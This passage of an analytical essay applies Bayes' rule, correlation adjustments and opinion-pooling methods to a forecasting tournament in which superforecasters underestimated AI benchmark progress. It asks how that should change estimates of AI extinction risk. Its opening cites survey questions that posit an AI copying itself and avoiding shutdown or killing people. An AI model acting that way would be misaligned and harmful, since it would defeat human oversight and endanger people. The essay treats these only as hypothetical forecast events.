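The answers could also change a lot with more thought. When concerned participants thought for about ten minutes about the question on AIs killing increasing numbers of people, their median risk if it happened was 37%. When they took about an hour on a later version, it was 17%, so the event went from raising their estimate of the risk to slightly lowering it. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%. The sceptics' answers changed too. On the question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown, they gave 0.25% in the quick version and 1% in the longer one,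 although the wording was nearly the same.

Part of the trouble is that people imagine different versions of the same event. A sceptic asked to suppose that an AI resists being shut down may picture a harmless technicality, while a concerned participant pictures a struggle with a government. They may also disagree about whether to consider only the event's direct effects or also what it would reveal about the world. For example, a new safety law might reduce the risk, but governments might pass it only because AI had become more dangerous.

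These problems are good reasons not to treat the numbers as precise. But ordinary forecasts of extinction by 2100 are just as hard to test, and without stated rules an outsider has to guess how a forecaster's beliefs fit together. A rule given in advance also makes it harder for a forecaster to decide afterwards that a surprise never mattered. The sceptics' answers are most useful for comparing one kind of evidence with another. Their two answers about AI avoiding shutdown, 0.25% and 1%, were both well above the 0.12% they gave for new mathematical results. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but avoiding shutdown ranks higher in both versions.

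## How much a few related questions reveal about a forecaster

An outsider can first use the superforecasters' missed AI forecasts to assess the narrow claim that domain experts judge AI capability better than superforecasters do. Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much the results should change the outsider's confidence in this claim. The hard part is deciding how much evidence four closely related questions provide.

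### Bayes' rule and the four AI questions

Bayes' rule is simplest when written in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Someone who thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false gives it odds of 1 to 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move them to odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

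We can apply the rule by treating each group's probabilities as a competing hypothesis about how likely the four AI achievements were. The domain experts had given the MATH result a 21.4% chance and the superforecasters had given it 9.3%, so the result was 2.3 times as probable under the experts' hypothesis.

| Question | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' | Likelihood ratio | Running product |
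|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4 ÷ 9.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25 ÷ 7.2 | 3.5 | 8.0 |
| QuALITY | 43.5 ÷ 20.1 | 2.2 | 17 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6 ÷ 2.3 | 3.7 | 65 |

If the four questions were independent, the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Someone who began undecided would end up more than 98% sure that the experts were the better judges.

This calculation only compares two accounts, and both could be poor. By the same calculation, a forecaster who had given every achievement a 90% chance would beat the experts by about 330 to 1. That forecaster might understand AI very well or might simply answer 90% to every question.

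The experts' probabilities may also come from very few people. Only five AI experts answered the tournament's question about AGI, and Hadshar reports that only nine answered a question about the arrival of advanced AI. If similarly few experts answered the benchmark questions, replacing one or two of them could have changed the ratios noticeably.

### One surprise behind four results

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if learning the answer to one question would not have changed anyone's expectations about the others. But the unexpected success of large language models drove all four results.

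The statistician Jacob Steinhardt, who had commissioned forecasts of AI benchmarks on Hypermind, reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that GPT-4 held the record on MMLU in June 2023 and that a further-trained version of GPT-4 held the record on MATH. The gain on MMLU came mainly from making the model larger. Answering QuALITY's questions about long passages is also a task for language models. The systems that won Olympiad gold two years later were experimental language models from Google and OpenAI.

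A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

effective number of questions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here r is the average correlation between the questions. The formula comes from how averaging measurements reduces error. Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance of the error by n. If the errors have a correlation of r, averaging divides the variance by only n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r), because the error they share doesn't cancel out.

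With r = 0.7, the four AI questions count as 4 ÷ 3.1, or about 1.29, independent questions. We can adjust the likelihood ratio of 65 by raising it to the power of 1.29 ÷ 4, the effective number of questions divided by the actual number, which reduces it to about 4.

| Average correlation, r | Effective number of questions | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the experts, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
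| 0 | 4 | 65 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 84% |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 79% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 76% |

If four questions are even moderately correlated (0.5 or more), we learn little more from them than we would from one or two.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem for sources that estimate an unknown quantity. They found that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on what they can provide together "tend to be remarkably low". In the formula above, the effective number of questions cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, however many questions there are, so with r = 0.7 the limit is about 1.4.

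Another hundred benchmark questions about the same wave of progress would therefore add almost no evidence. If each favoured the experts as strongly as the average question in the table, the total, now 3.8 to 1, would rise to at most 4.4 to 1. A single unrelated question that favoured them as strongly would raise it to about 11 to 1.

Shrinking the ratio in this way is only an approximation, and nobody has measured r for these questions. Clemen and Winkler's result also concerns errors in numerical estimates, so it applies only by analogy to events that either happen or don't. De Kluyver, Carraway and Pessemier (1985), in *Evaluating correlated outcomes and sources of new information*, found that different assumptions about correlation can lead to contradictory conclusions about the value of further information, and recommended stating those assumptions openly.

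### A model with a shared surprise

A fuller method builds the common cause into the calculation. Suppose that progress on each question has two parts, one common to all four and one specific to the question:

progress on a question = √r × shared surprise + √(1 − r) × specific surprise

Both kinds of surprise follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An achievement happens if progress on its question passes a threshold. For each group, we choose thresholds that reproduce the probabilities the group gave. We then calculate the chance of all four achievements happening for each possible size of the shared surprise, and average those chances, weighted by how likely each size is.

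| Correlation, r | Chance of all four on the experts' account | Chance of all four on the superforecasters' account | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% | 0.003% | 65 |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.43% | 7 |
| 0.7 | 5.3% | 1.0% | 5 |
| 1 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

These ratios are slightly higher than those from the shortcut, but they support the same conclusion. If the correlation were perfect, any surprise large enough to produce the Olympiad result, the least likely of the achievements, would produce the others too, so the Olympiad question alone would determine the ratio.

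One way to choose r is to consider how much one surprising result should have changed the forecast for another. The superforecasters gave the MMLU result a 7.2% chance. Under the model, learning in 2022 that the surprising MATH result would definitely happen should have raised that to about 26% if r is 0.5, or about 39% if r is 0.7. A reader who thinks 39% is too low, given that one AI model set both records in 2023, would need an r above 0.7.

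*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports experiments comparing several ways of asking people how strongly two quantities are related. Estimates varied less when people stated the correlation directly than when it was derived from their answers to other questions, and averaging the results of several methods could improve the estimate. A reader could therefore estimate r directly, derive it from a question like the one about MMLU, and average the two.

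The model uses the same correlation for every pair of questions, although MATH and the Olympiad presumably have more in common with each other than with QuALITY. It also assumes that both groups would agree on r, but the experts may have had a better idea of how much the four questions depended on language models, which would itself be knowledge about AI.

### Bad luck or bad calibration

If a forecaster correctly gave 38 unrelated events a 2.3% chance each, at least one would happen about 59% of the time. Anyone who searched for the worst miss afterwards would probably find one that looked embarrassing.

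A reader can use Bayes' rule to weigh bad luck against poor calibration. Suppose that, if a forecaster is poorly calibrated, events they call 2.3% likely happen 10% of the time. If one such event happens, the odds of poor calibration rise by a factor of 10/2.3, or about 4.3. A reader who initially thought there was a 10% chance of poor calibration would raise this to about 33%. The calculation assumes that the reader chose the question before knowing how it would turn out.

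Luck probably played a part in the Olympiad result. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the contest usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but the 2025 contest had only one hard problem. The AI systems failed that one and solved the other five, which was just enough for gold. According to difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, only one other contest since 2000 had as many problems of medium difficulty or below. With a second hard problem, the same systems might have missed gold.

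However, luck can at most explain why AI won gold in 2025 rather than later. *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that several AI systems achieved perfect scores at the 2026 Olympiad. If the 2025 problems had been harder, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have looked much better that summer, but their general view of AI's mathematical ability would have looked wrong a year later.

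Luck is a less plausible explanation for the misses on MATH and MMLU, because the superforecasters had some warning. In July 2022, the language model Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best score in 2024 was only 55%. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to foresee Minerva, perhaps partly because they ran out of time. He adds that the AI experts may have done better in that stage only because they had heard of Minerva before they answered.

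The superforecasters had raised their forecasts by the final stage. At least one participant had warned "to not underestimate future progress", citing Steinhardt's earlier results, in which forecasters predicted a MATH score of 12.7% and the actual score was 50.3%. The superforecasters' final forecasts were still too low, which counts against the idea that they had merely missed one piece of news.

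The superforecasters' stated ranges also seem to have been too narrow. Their forecasts implied a 5% chance that the 2024 score on each benchmark would exceed their 95th percentile, but in August 2023 Metaculus users put the chance at 25% for MATH and 50% for MMLU. Metaculus users gave 15% and 30% chances that the scores would exceed the AI experts' 95th percentiles. Both groups looked overconfident, the superforecasters more so. But the 2024 results were not yet known, so Steinhardt was comparing old forecasts with newer ones, and the same progress in language models had influenced both of the newer forecasts.

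### What counts as the outcome

The likelihood ratio for each benchmark also depends on which outcome we count. Participants forecast scores by giving percentiles, which researchers had to convert into the probability of an outcome. That outcome could have been a score at least as high as the actual one, or a score within some range around it.

Suppose superforecasters expect a score of 70% and experts expect 80%, and each group's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The actual score is 82%.

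| How we describe the outcome | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 82% | 42% | 11.5% | 3.7 |
| Between 80% and 85% | 19% | 9% | 2.1 |
| At least 75% | 69% | 31% | 2.2 |

The ratios differ considerably, even though the forecasts and the score are the same in every row. Over four independent questions, a ratio of 3.7 would compound to 187, and a ratio of 2.1 to only 19. The 65 to 1 figure therefore depends partly on the researchers' choices, even before we allow for correlation.

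The MATH question shows that a small change in the definition can make the experts look much less prescient. According to Steinhardt, the AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. A similar Metaculus question, *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (Barnett, 2021), resolved at 94.8%. The experts' percentiles imply only about a 5% chance of a score at least that high, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that they gave 21.4% to the outcome it used. The institute may have used a different date or different rules about which systems counted, or it may have combined the individual forecasts in another way.

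The Olympiad's ratio of 3.7 depends on the date in the question. If the question had asked whether AI would win gold by a much later year, both groups would have given high probabilities, and the ratio would have been closer to 1. The date used isn't arbitrary, though, because it is when AI won gold.

### Four questions or thirty-eight

Whether the forecasting record favors superforecasters or domain experts depends largely on which questions are counted. People talk about the AI questions because superforecasters missed them, but over all 38 resolved questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, so the full set gives little reason to prefer either.

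Choosing a subject after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence. If the superforecasters' probabilities were right, the chance that the results on a given subject would favour the experts by 4 to 1 or more would be at most one in four, because the likelihood ratio against correct probabilities averages 1, so large ratios must be rare. The resolved questions covered roughly five subjects. If these were unrelated and the superforecasters' probabilities were right, a critic who picked their worst subject would have up to a 76% chance of finding a ratio of 4 to 1 or more against them.

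The critic can reasonably reply that the dispute was about AI from the beginning. Someone deciding in 2022 whom to trust about extinction from AI would have picked the AI questions before knowing how the forecasters would do on them. In that case, nobody searched for questions the forecasters got wrong, so the 4 to 1 ratio needs no correction for such a search.

The choice of questions within AI is a more serious problem, because the 38 may include other indicators of AI progress besides these four. A fair test would include every AI question that had resolved, whether or not the answer was surprising.

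Which questions to include also depends on the claim being tested. The four AI questions can test whether experts judge AI capability better than superforecasters, but testing whether they judge new technology better would also require the questions on hydrogen and carbon capture, where the superforecasters' medians were closer to the truth. Suppose the two climate results together favoured the superforecasters by 2 to 1. Combined with the 4 to 1 from AI, the result would be only 2 to 1 in favour of the experts. The climate ratio is invented because the institute's summary gives the medians for those questions but not the probabilities.

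### Many forecasters, one mistake

Correlation between forecasters matters as well as correlation between questions. The superforecasters had read similar material and discussed it in teams, so their answers were not independent. Their extinction median therefore doesn't deserve more authority than the AI experts' just because it combines 88 answers instead of 29.

The same formula shows how little the extra people add. If the errors of any two people in a group have a correlation of 0.5, 88 superforecasters are equivalent to about 1.98 independent forecasters, and 29 experts to about 1.93. Even with a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to only 4.8 and 4.4. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines how much one more expert adds when that expert's errors are correlated with those of the experts already consulted, which is almost nothing for groups this large.

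*Combining Overlapping Information* deals with experts whose opinions are dependent because they share information. If fifty forecasters all rely on the same article about slowing progress in AI, their agreement adds little to the evidence in the article. If the article turns out to be wrong, we shouldn't count fifty separate failures. The four AI misses should count against the outlook that the superforecasters shared, but we shouldn't multiply that evidence by the number of people who were wrong.

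A group's record is also a poor guide to any one member's accuracy. Some superforecasters will have given much higher probabilities to AI progress than the group did, so their records on the four questions would be much better. A reader with the individual forecasts could judge each person separately.

Steinhardt's results suggest that following AI closely may matter more than being an AI expert. He ranked Metaculus users about equal with himself at predicting progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, followed by the tournament's AI experts, the tournament's superforecasters and finally the forecasters on Hypermind. Most Metaculus users are not AI experts. If they did well because they followed AI closely, the evidence that experts judge AI better is partly evidence that people who pay attention to AI judge it better, and a superforecaster could join that group by reading more.

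A participant in both contests wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's article that they had not answered the MMLU question, among others, because they had known GPT-4's result months before the public did. A forecaster who used the same information could have looked very skilled on several questions without being good at predicting AI in general.

### What the geopolitical record adds

The calculations so far have started from even odds. Someone who takes the superforecasters' earlier record into account should start from different odds, because that record contains far more questions than the tournament did.

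According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, the superforecasters' combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.195 for those of ordinary participants. An advantage like this becomes convincing over many questions, even if each provides little evidence. If each of 200 independent questions favoured the superforecasters by only 1.05 to 1, all 200 together would favour them by about 17,000 to 1.

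Multiplying the 17,000 to 1 figure by the likelihood ratio from the AI questions would be wrong, because the two concern different claims. The 17,000 to 1 would be evidence that superforecasters are better than ordinary forecasters at geopolitics. It is evidence that they are better than AI experts at judging AI only to the extent that skill at geopolitics carries over to AI.

A simple model shows how the record should enter. Suppose that there is some chance that the superforecasters' skill transfers well enough to make them better than experts at judging AI. If it doesn't transfer, either group is equally likely to be better. The starting probability that the experts are better is then:

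(1 − chance of transfer) × 50%

| Chance of transfer | Starting confidence in the experts | After a likelihood ratio of 4 | After a likelihood ratio of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 73% | 98% |
| 50% | 25% | 57% | 96% |
| 80% | 10% | 31% | 88% |

If there is a 50% chance that forecasting skill transfers from geopolitics to AI, no amount of success by superforecasters at predicting elections could bring the starting confidence in the experts below 25%. The superforecasters' record already leaves little doubt about their skill at geopolitics, and more questions of the same kind wouldn't show whether that skill applies to AI.

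The table also shows why the correlation between the AI questions matters so much. If the questions were independent, the four misses would lead anyone with a reasonable starting opinion to favour the experts, even someone who had strongly favoured the superforecasters. With a ratio of 4, people who disagree about transfer will still disagree after seeing the misses. Someone who thinks transfer is 80% likely can reasonably continue to think the superforecasters are probably the better judges of AI.

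A reader might have other reasons to start below or above even odds. In 2022, Steinhardt had the impression from informal conversations that AI experts underestimated progress even more than generalists did. He changed his mind after comparing the two groups' formal forecasts. He suspected that experts think harder when they have to write down numbers and can earn a small reward for accuracy, and that the experts who volunteer forecasts are more likely to be right. The second explanation would make the tournament's AI experts a misleading guide to AI experts in general.

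### Which further results would help

A new result can favor the experts or the superforecasters only if the two groups gave it different probabilities. If both gave an event a 30% chance, the likelihood ratio is 1 whether or not it happens. Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about future tournaments, acknowledges that the groups agreed on many of the 2022 tournament's short-run questions while disagreeing strongly about the risks those questions were meant to predict. For example, one question due in 2030 asks how many international public health emergencies will each have killed at least 10,000 people, and both groups predicted about two.

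The 2030 question about whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists looks more promising, because the domain experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters only 1%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1, so only a yes would be informative. Even the 9 to 1 ratio is doubtful, because it depends on five people's forecasts. Across 12 to 15 experts from all fields, the figure was 3%, which would make the ratio 3 to 1. A yes would also probably result from the same advance in language models that produced the first four surprises, so it would add less evidence than an independent result with the same ratio.

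The question about advanced AI has a similar weakness. It requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview and learn a difficult video game. The experts' 5th percentile for when this would happen was 2029, and the superforecasters' was 2035. If no such system exists by the end of 2030, both groups will have expected that, so the result will show almost nothing about which group forecasts better.

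Further results on the old benchmarks will probably add even less. Metaculus forecasters expected the best score on QuALITY's hard questions to be about 97% by 2030. When almost everyone expects a score near the maximum, few forecasters are likely to be far wrong. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. They also consider the lack of resolved forecasts a major weakness of research on when AGI will arrive.

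Superforecasters and experts made much the same mistake about how fast spending on AI would grow, even though this question might seem more independent because spending depends on investors as well as on technical progress. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected the cost of the largest training runs to rise by 6.4% to 11% a year, and experts from all fields expected 5.7% to 19.5%. Epoch AI's estimates ranged from 34% to 91.4%. Rapid growth in spending would be further evidence that both groups were too cautious, but only weak evidence about which was better.

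Better candidates among the 2030 questions are about the wider economy, including labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US output from software and information services. AI could keep improving while employment barely changes, because companies adopt it slowly or workers move to other jobs, so these results should be less correlated with the benchmark results. They also bear on how much AI will change the world, a disagreement the benchmarks don't settle. Their value will depend on how far apart the two groups' forecasts turn out to be.

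The climate questions due in 2030, on hydrogen, carbon capture, and solar and wind power, are more clearly independent of language models. They can show whether superforecasters are generally cautious about new technology, though not who judges AI better. If experts have again overestimated carbon capture, it will seem more likely that their higher AI forecasts also came from general enthusiasm for their own fields.

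New questions could provide better evidence than any of these. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a continuing survey by the Forecasting Research Institute whose expert members include highly cited AI scientists, economists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Everyone on the panel already knows how successful language models have been, so surprise at that success can't explain their future errors as it explained the errors of 2022. The most useful questions would be ones on which superforecasters and experts disagree, which further improvement in language models alone would not settle, and on which AI could realistically disappoint. Two such questions, each unrelated to the first four and each with an average ratio of 2.8 in favour of the experts, would raise the evidence from about 4 to 1 to about 30 to 1. If both favoured the superforecasters by the same amount,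 the experts' advantage would disappear.

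## From a judgement of reliability to a revised extinction estimate

A reader who puts the odds at 4 to 1 that the experts are better judges of AI still needs a rule for turning that trust into a probability of extinction. A reader who starts by trusting both groups equally and averages the superforecasters' 0.38% with the AI experts' 3% gets 1.69%. The four missed AI forecasts could leave this figure almost unchanged or multiply it several times, depending on which reasonable rule the reader uses and what they believed before hearing from either group.

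### Moving weight to the experts

The simplest rule keeps both estimates and changes their weights. If even odds become 4 to 1, the experts get 80% of the weight:

(80% × 3%) + (20% × 0.38%) = 2.48%

This takes for granted that whoever judges AI's capabilities better also judges its dangers better. A reader who doubts this can add a transfer parameter, t, which is the probability that reliability about capability has any bearing on reliability about risk. If it does, the experts deserve 80% of the weight. If it doesn't, the benchmark results are irrelevant and the weights stay equal:

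experts' weight = (t × 80%) + ((1 − t) × 50%)

If t is 0.3, the experts' weight is 59% and the estimate is 1.93%. The four misses then raise the estimate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Nobody has measured t. A value of 0.3 is close to the modest correlations Tetlock found between political experts' skill inside and outside their speciality, but a correlation isn't a probability, so the comparison is loose.

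A reader who had trusted the superforecasters more would raise their estimate by a larger proportion. Someone who gave them 90% of the weight would start at 0.64%. Odds of 4 to 1 would raise that to 1.19% if t is 1, and to 0.80% if t is 0.3.

Reweighting can't produce an estimate above the highest one in the pool, so the reader's estimate could not exceed 3% however many AI questions the superforecasters had got wrong. The limit is 3% only because the calculation reduces each group to its median. In the data that Grilo analysed, the highest individual forecast of AI extinction was 3.19% a year, which compounds to about 92% by 2100. Weighting individual participants by their records on AI could therefore produce an estimate well above 3%.

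A forecaster writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 applied this rule in public. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the author's own analysis gave a 42.22% chance of "doom" from AI, while the superforecasters in a recent survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.88%. The author had given superforecasters 80% of the weight a year earlier and now gave them 60%, partly because they had underestimated AI progress:

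(60% × 0.88%) + (40% × 42.22%) = 17.42%

At the old weight, the estimate would have been 9.15%, so cutting the superforecasters' weight by a quarter nearly doubled it. Their own number contributes only about half a percentage point of the 17.42%, so they affect the result mainly by taking weight away from the author's own view. The author admits that the 60% weight is "largely arbitrary" and that a logarithmic average would have been another option. That would have given 4.9%, so the choice of average made more difference than the change in trust.

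### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

To average log-odds, the reader converts both probabilities into odds, averages the logarithms of those odds, and converts the result back into a probability. With equal weights, the combined odds are the square root of the product of the two odds. When the two probabilities are small and different, the result is always lower than their average.

| Experts' weight | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
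|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 59% | 1.93% | 1.29% |
| 80% | 2.48% | 1.99% |

With equal weights, the two methods differ by 0.62 percentage points, more than twice the effect of the four misses when t is 0.3.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the higher figures. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log-odds gives every outcome 32.5%, so the total is only 97.5%. Commenters replied that one can rescale the answers to add up to 100%. The author objected that the probability of one outcome would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

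A stronger argument for averaging probabilities applies if one group has the right account of AI and the reader doesn't know which. The correct probability is then exactly the average of the two groups' probabilities, weighted by the chance that each group is right, and Bayes' rule shifts weight toward whichever group predicts events better. Averaging log-odds has the advantage that, when everyone agrees how strongly new evidence bears on the question, updating before averaging gives the same result as updating after. But this holds only if the weights stay fixed, and we are examining the missed forecasts to find out whether the weights should change.

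Averaging probabilities throws away information about how low the lowest estimate is. If the superforecasters had said one in a million instead of 0.38%, the equal-weight average would fall only from 1.69% to 1.50%, while the log-odds average would fall to about 0.02%. The equal-weight average would barely reflect the lower number even if the superforecasters had excellent reasons for it, whereas the log-odds average would let it dominate even if it was careless.

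One commenter on the essay simulated experts who see the same evidence unfold but at different times, so that an extreme forecast usually comes from someone who has seen more. Averaging log-odds did better in this simulation and, according to the commenter, also does better on Metaculus questions. The method is less promising for extinction forecasts, because people's answers can change enormously with the format of the question, so a tiny number is poor evidence that the forecaster knows more. Averaging log-odds also gives a probability of zero if even one forecast is exactly zero, and the tournament had seven such forecasts.

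The choice of average matters even more when combining individuals' estimates. Grilo averaged the yearly risk across both groups, excluding zeros. Compounded to 2100, these averages give about 8.9% for the ordinary mean, 1.0% for the median and 0.43% for the geometric mean. The 1.69% in the running example thus already depends on using the median within each group and the ordinary mean between groups.

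### Correcting for a bias

A reader who thinks the superforecasters err in a known direction can adjust their estimate itself instead of the weight they give it, usually by multiplying the odds. Tripling the superforecasters' odds of extinction raises their estimate from 0.38% to 1.13%, and multiplying the odds by ten raises it to 3.67%. The method sets no limit below 100% on the revised estimate, so the result depends on the factor the reader chooses.

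A factor of three might come from the benchmark questions. Tripling the superforecasters' odds gives probabilities of about 24% for MATH, 19% for MMLU, 43% for QuALITY and 7% for the Olympiad, close to the experts' 21%, 25%, 44% and 9%. Multiplying the odds by ten raises the superforecasters' average probability across the four questions from 9.7% to about 46%, which is close to even.

But the four results show only the direction of the error on these questions. They can't determine the size of the correction. All four events happened, so a larger factor always fits better than a smaller one. The size has to come from other evidence, such as the comparison with the experts.

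It is also unclear why a factor derived from benchmark questions should apply to extinction. Multiplying the odds by ten is equivalent to updating on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. In 2022 the superforecasters may have overlooked evidence that strong about how quickly language models would improve, but the same evidence could be much weaker when the question is whether AI will kill everyone.

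The result depends heavily on which judgement the reader corrects:

- If the superforecasters were wrong only about whether AGI will arrive by 2100, multiplying the odds by ten raises that probability from 75% to 97%. Their extinction estimate rises in proportion, from 0.38% to 0.49%.
- If they were wrong about AGI arriving by 2070, the same factor raises their 13% to 60%. Their own answers about what would follow then imply nearly three times as much extinction risk, or about 1.1%.
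- If they were wrong by a factor of ten about extinction itself, their estimate becomes 3.67%.

Raising the superforecasters' estimate about threefold is therefore defensible for someone who accepts their views about danger but thinks they badly misjudged timing. Raising it tenfold requires a reason to think they were equally wrong about whether people can control AI and survive its failures. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* suggests that superforecasters might have missed the risks by a "similar margin" to their misses on capability. That is a reason to correct their estimate, although the author changed only the weight given to it.

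The experts also underestimated AI, so their estimates need a correction too, whatever factor the reader chooses for the superforecasters. Tripling the experts' odds on the four questions raises their average probability to about 47%, the same level the superforecasters reach with a factor of ten. Correcting only the superforecasters by ten would put their extinction estimate at 3.67%, above the experts', which makes little sense because the experts made smaller errors. Correcting both groups gives 3.67% and 8.49%, with an average of 6.1%. This is more than twice the highest estimate from reweighting, and it depends on the weakest assumption, that errors about benchmarks and errors about extinction are the same size.

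### Falling back on one's own view

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, modelled how results from less than fully reliable instruments can support a hypothesis. In their approach, a reliable source reports the truth, while an unreliable one gives answers unrelated to it, like a coin toss. The person receiving the report doesn't know which kind of source it is. The less they trust the source, the less its report changes what they believe.

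The same reasoning applies to a forecast of 0.38%, even though it isn't a yes-or-no report. If the superforecasters' number carries no information, the reader should use their own prior, the probability they would have held without consulting either group. In the running example, the weight the superforecasters lose now goes to this prior instead of the experts. With t at 0.3, the superforecasters keep 41% of the weight, the experts keep their 50%, and the prior gets 9%.

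A reader whose prior was 3% reaches 1.93%, the same as before, and one whose prior was 30% reaches 4.36%. But if the reader's prior was 0.1%, the estimate falls slightly, from 1.69% to 1.66%, because even the superforecasters' estimate was higher than that prior. Learning that AI advanced faster than the superforecasters expected makes this reader trust them less, and therefore think extinction slightly less likely.

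The table shows how the answer varies with the reader's prior, the transfer parameter and the correlation between the four AI questions. The calculation uses a likelihood ratio of 65 for a correlation of zero and 4 for a correlation of 0.7.

| Correlation between questions | Transfer, t | Prior of 0.1% | Prior of 3% | Prior of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.68% | 1.82% | 3.13% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.65% | 2.07% | 6.00% |
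| 0 | 1 | 1.55% | 2.96% | 16.05% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.68% | 1.77% | 2.58% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.66% | 1.93% | 4.36% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.61% | 2.48% | 10.58% |

The reader's prior affects the extinction estimate most. From the middle case of 1.93%, changing the prior moves the estimate between 1.66% and 4.36%. Changing the transfer parameter moves it between 1.77% and 2.48%, and removing the correlation raises it only to 2.07%. The correlation strongly affects how sure we can be that the experts judge AI capability better, but it has little effect on the extinction estimate unless that advantage transfers to risk. Transfer also limits the influence of the prior, because it determines how much weight moves.

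These figures assume that the reader began by deferring completely to the two groups. Few people who would otherwise put the risk at 30% would do that, and anyone who had already given the superforecasters less weight would change their estimate less. The table also keeps trust in the experts the same, although they made forecasting errors too. If nine percentage points of weight instead moved from each group to the prior, with t at 0.3, the three readers' estimates would be 1.40%, 1.93% and 6.79%.

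Two readers who began with the same estimate can therefore end up with different ones after seeing the same results, because they have different opinions to fall back on. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that people can also diverge on shared evidence because they start with different views of a source's reliability, even when their opinions about the question itself don't affect how they treat that evidence.

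We should fall back on a prior if a source's answers are random, but correct for the bias if its errors are consistent. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too low is still useful once its owner knows about the fault. Claveau, in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, criticises Bovens and Hartmann for treating unreliable sources as if they answered at random. The superforecasters' four AI errors all ran in the same direction, which looks more like a bias than noise. However, a single surprise about language models could have caused all four, and the size of their errors about AI progress wouldn't show how far off their extinction estimates are.

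### Counting the same evidence twice

Rapid AI progress is also direct evidence about the risk, regardless of who failed to predict it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a 2026 survey in which the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progressed rapidly. The survey used the 2022 tournament's definition of catastrophe. Even the more optimistic participants agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt.

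If someone used these figures, ignored any outcome between the two scenarios, and raised the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 3.6% to 6.8%. This would happen even if their opinion of every forecaster stayed the same. But raising the chance of rapid progress that much would be a large response to a few benchmark results. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, and no mathematics test can establish that this will happen.

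A reader can use the same progress both to revise the risk and to judge the forecasters. Bayes' rule requires both. Each group's estimate should become its estimate given the progress, and each group's weight should grow in proportion to the probability it had given that progress:

new estimate = (s × Pₛ × Rₛ + e × Pₑ × Rₑ) ÷ (s × Pₛ + e × Pₑ)

Here s and e are the starting weights of the superforecasters and the experts, P is the probability each group gave to the progress, and R is the extinction risk each group would estimate after it. Suppose the progress raises the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to 0.5% and the experts' from 3% to 4%. With odds of 4 to 1 for the experts and full transfer, the new estimate is 3.3%. This is above the old ceiling of 3% because the pooled estimates have also risen.

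It is a mistake to apply the same correction twice. Expecting AGI sooner than the superforecasters did might justify tripling their odds of extinction, which gives a probability of 1.13%. Tripling the odds again because superforecasters underestimate AI progress would give 3.3%. But that underestimate was already the reason for expecting AGI sooner, so the second tripling rests on no new evidence.

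This mistake is easier to make with new forecasts, because they already include some response to recent events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. According to *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, the median superforecaster now puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.4%, compared with 2.13% in the 2022 tournament, an increase of only about 13% in the odds. A reader who wanted to triple the 2022 odds should therefore multiply the 2026 odds by about 2.7. The comparison is rough because different people took part, but it suggests that superforecasters have so far made only a small part of any such correction.

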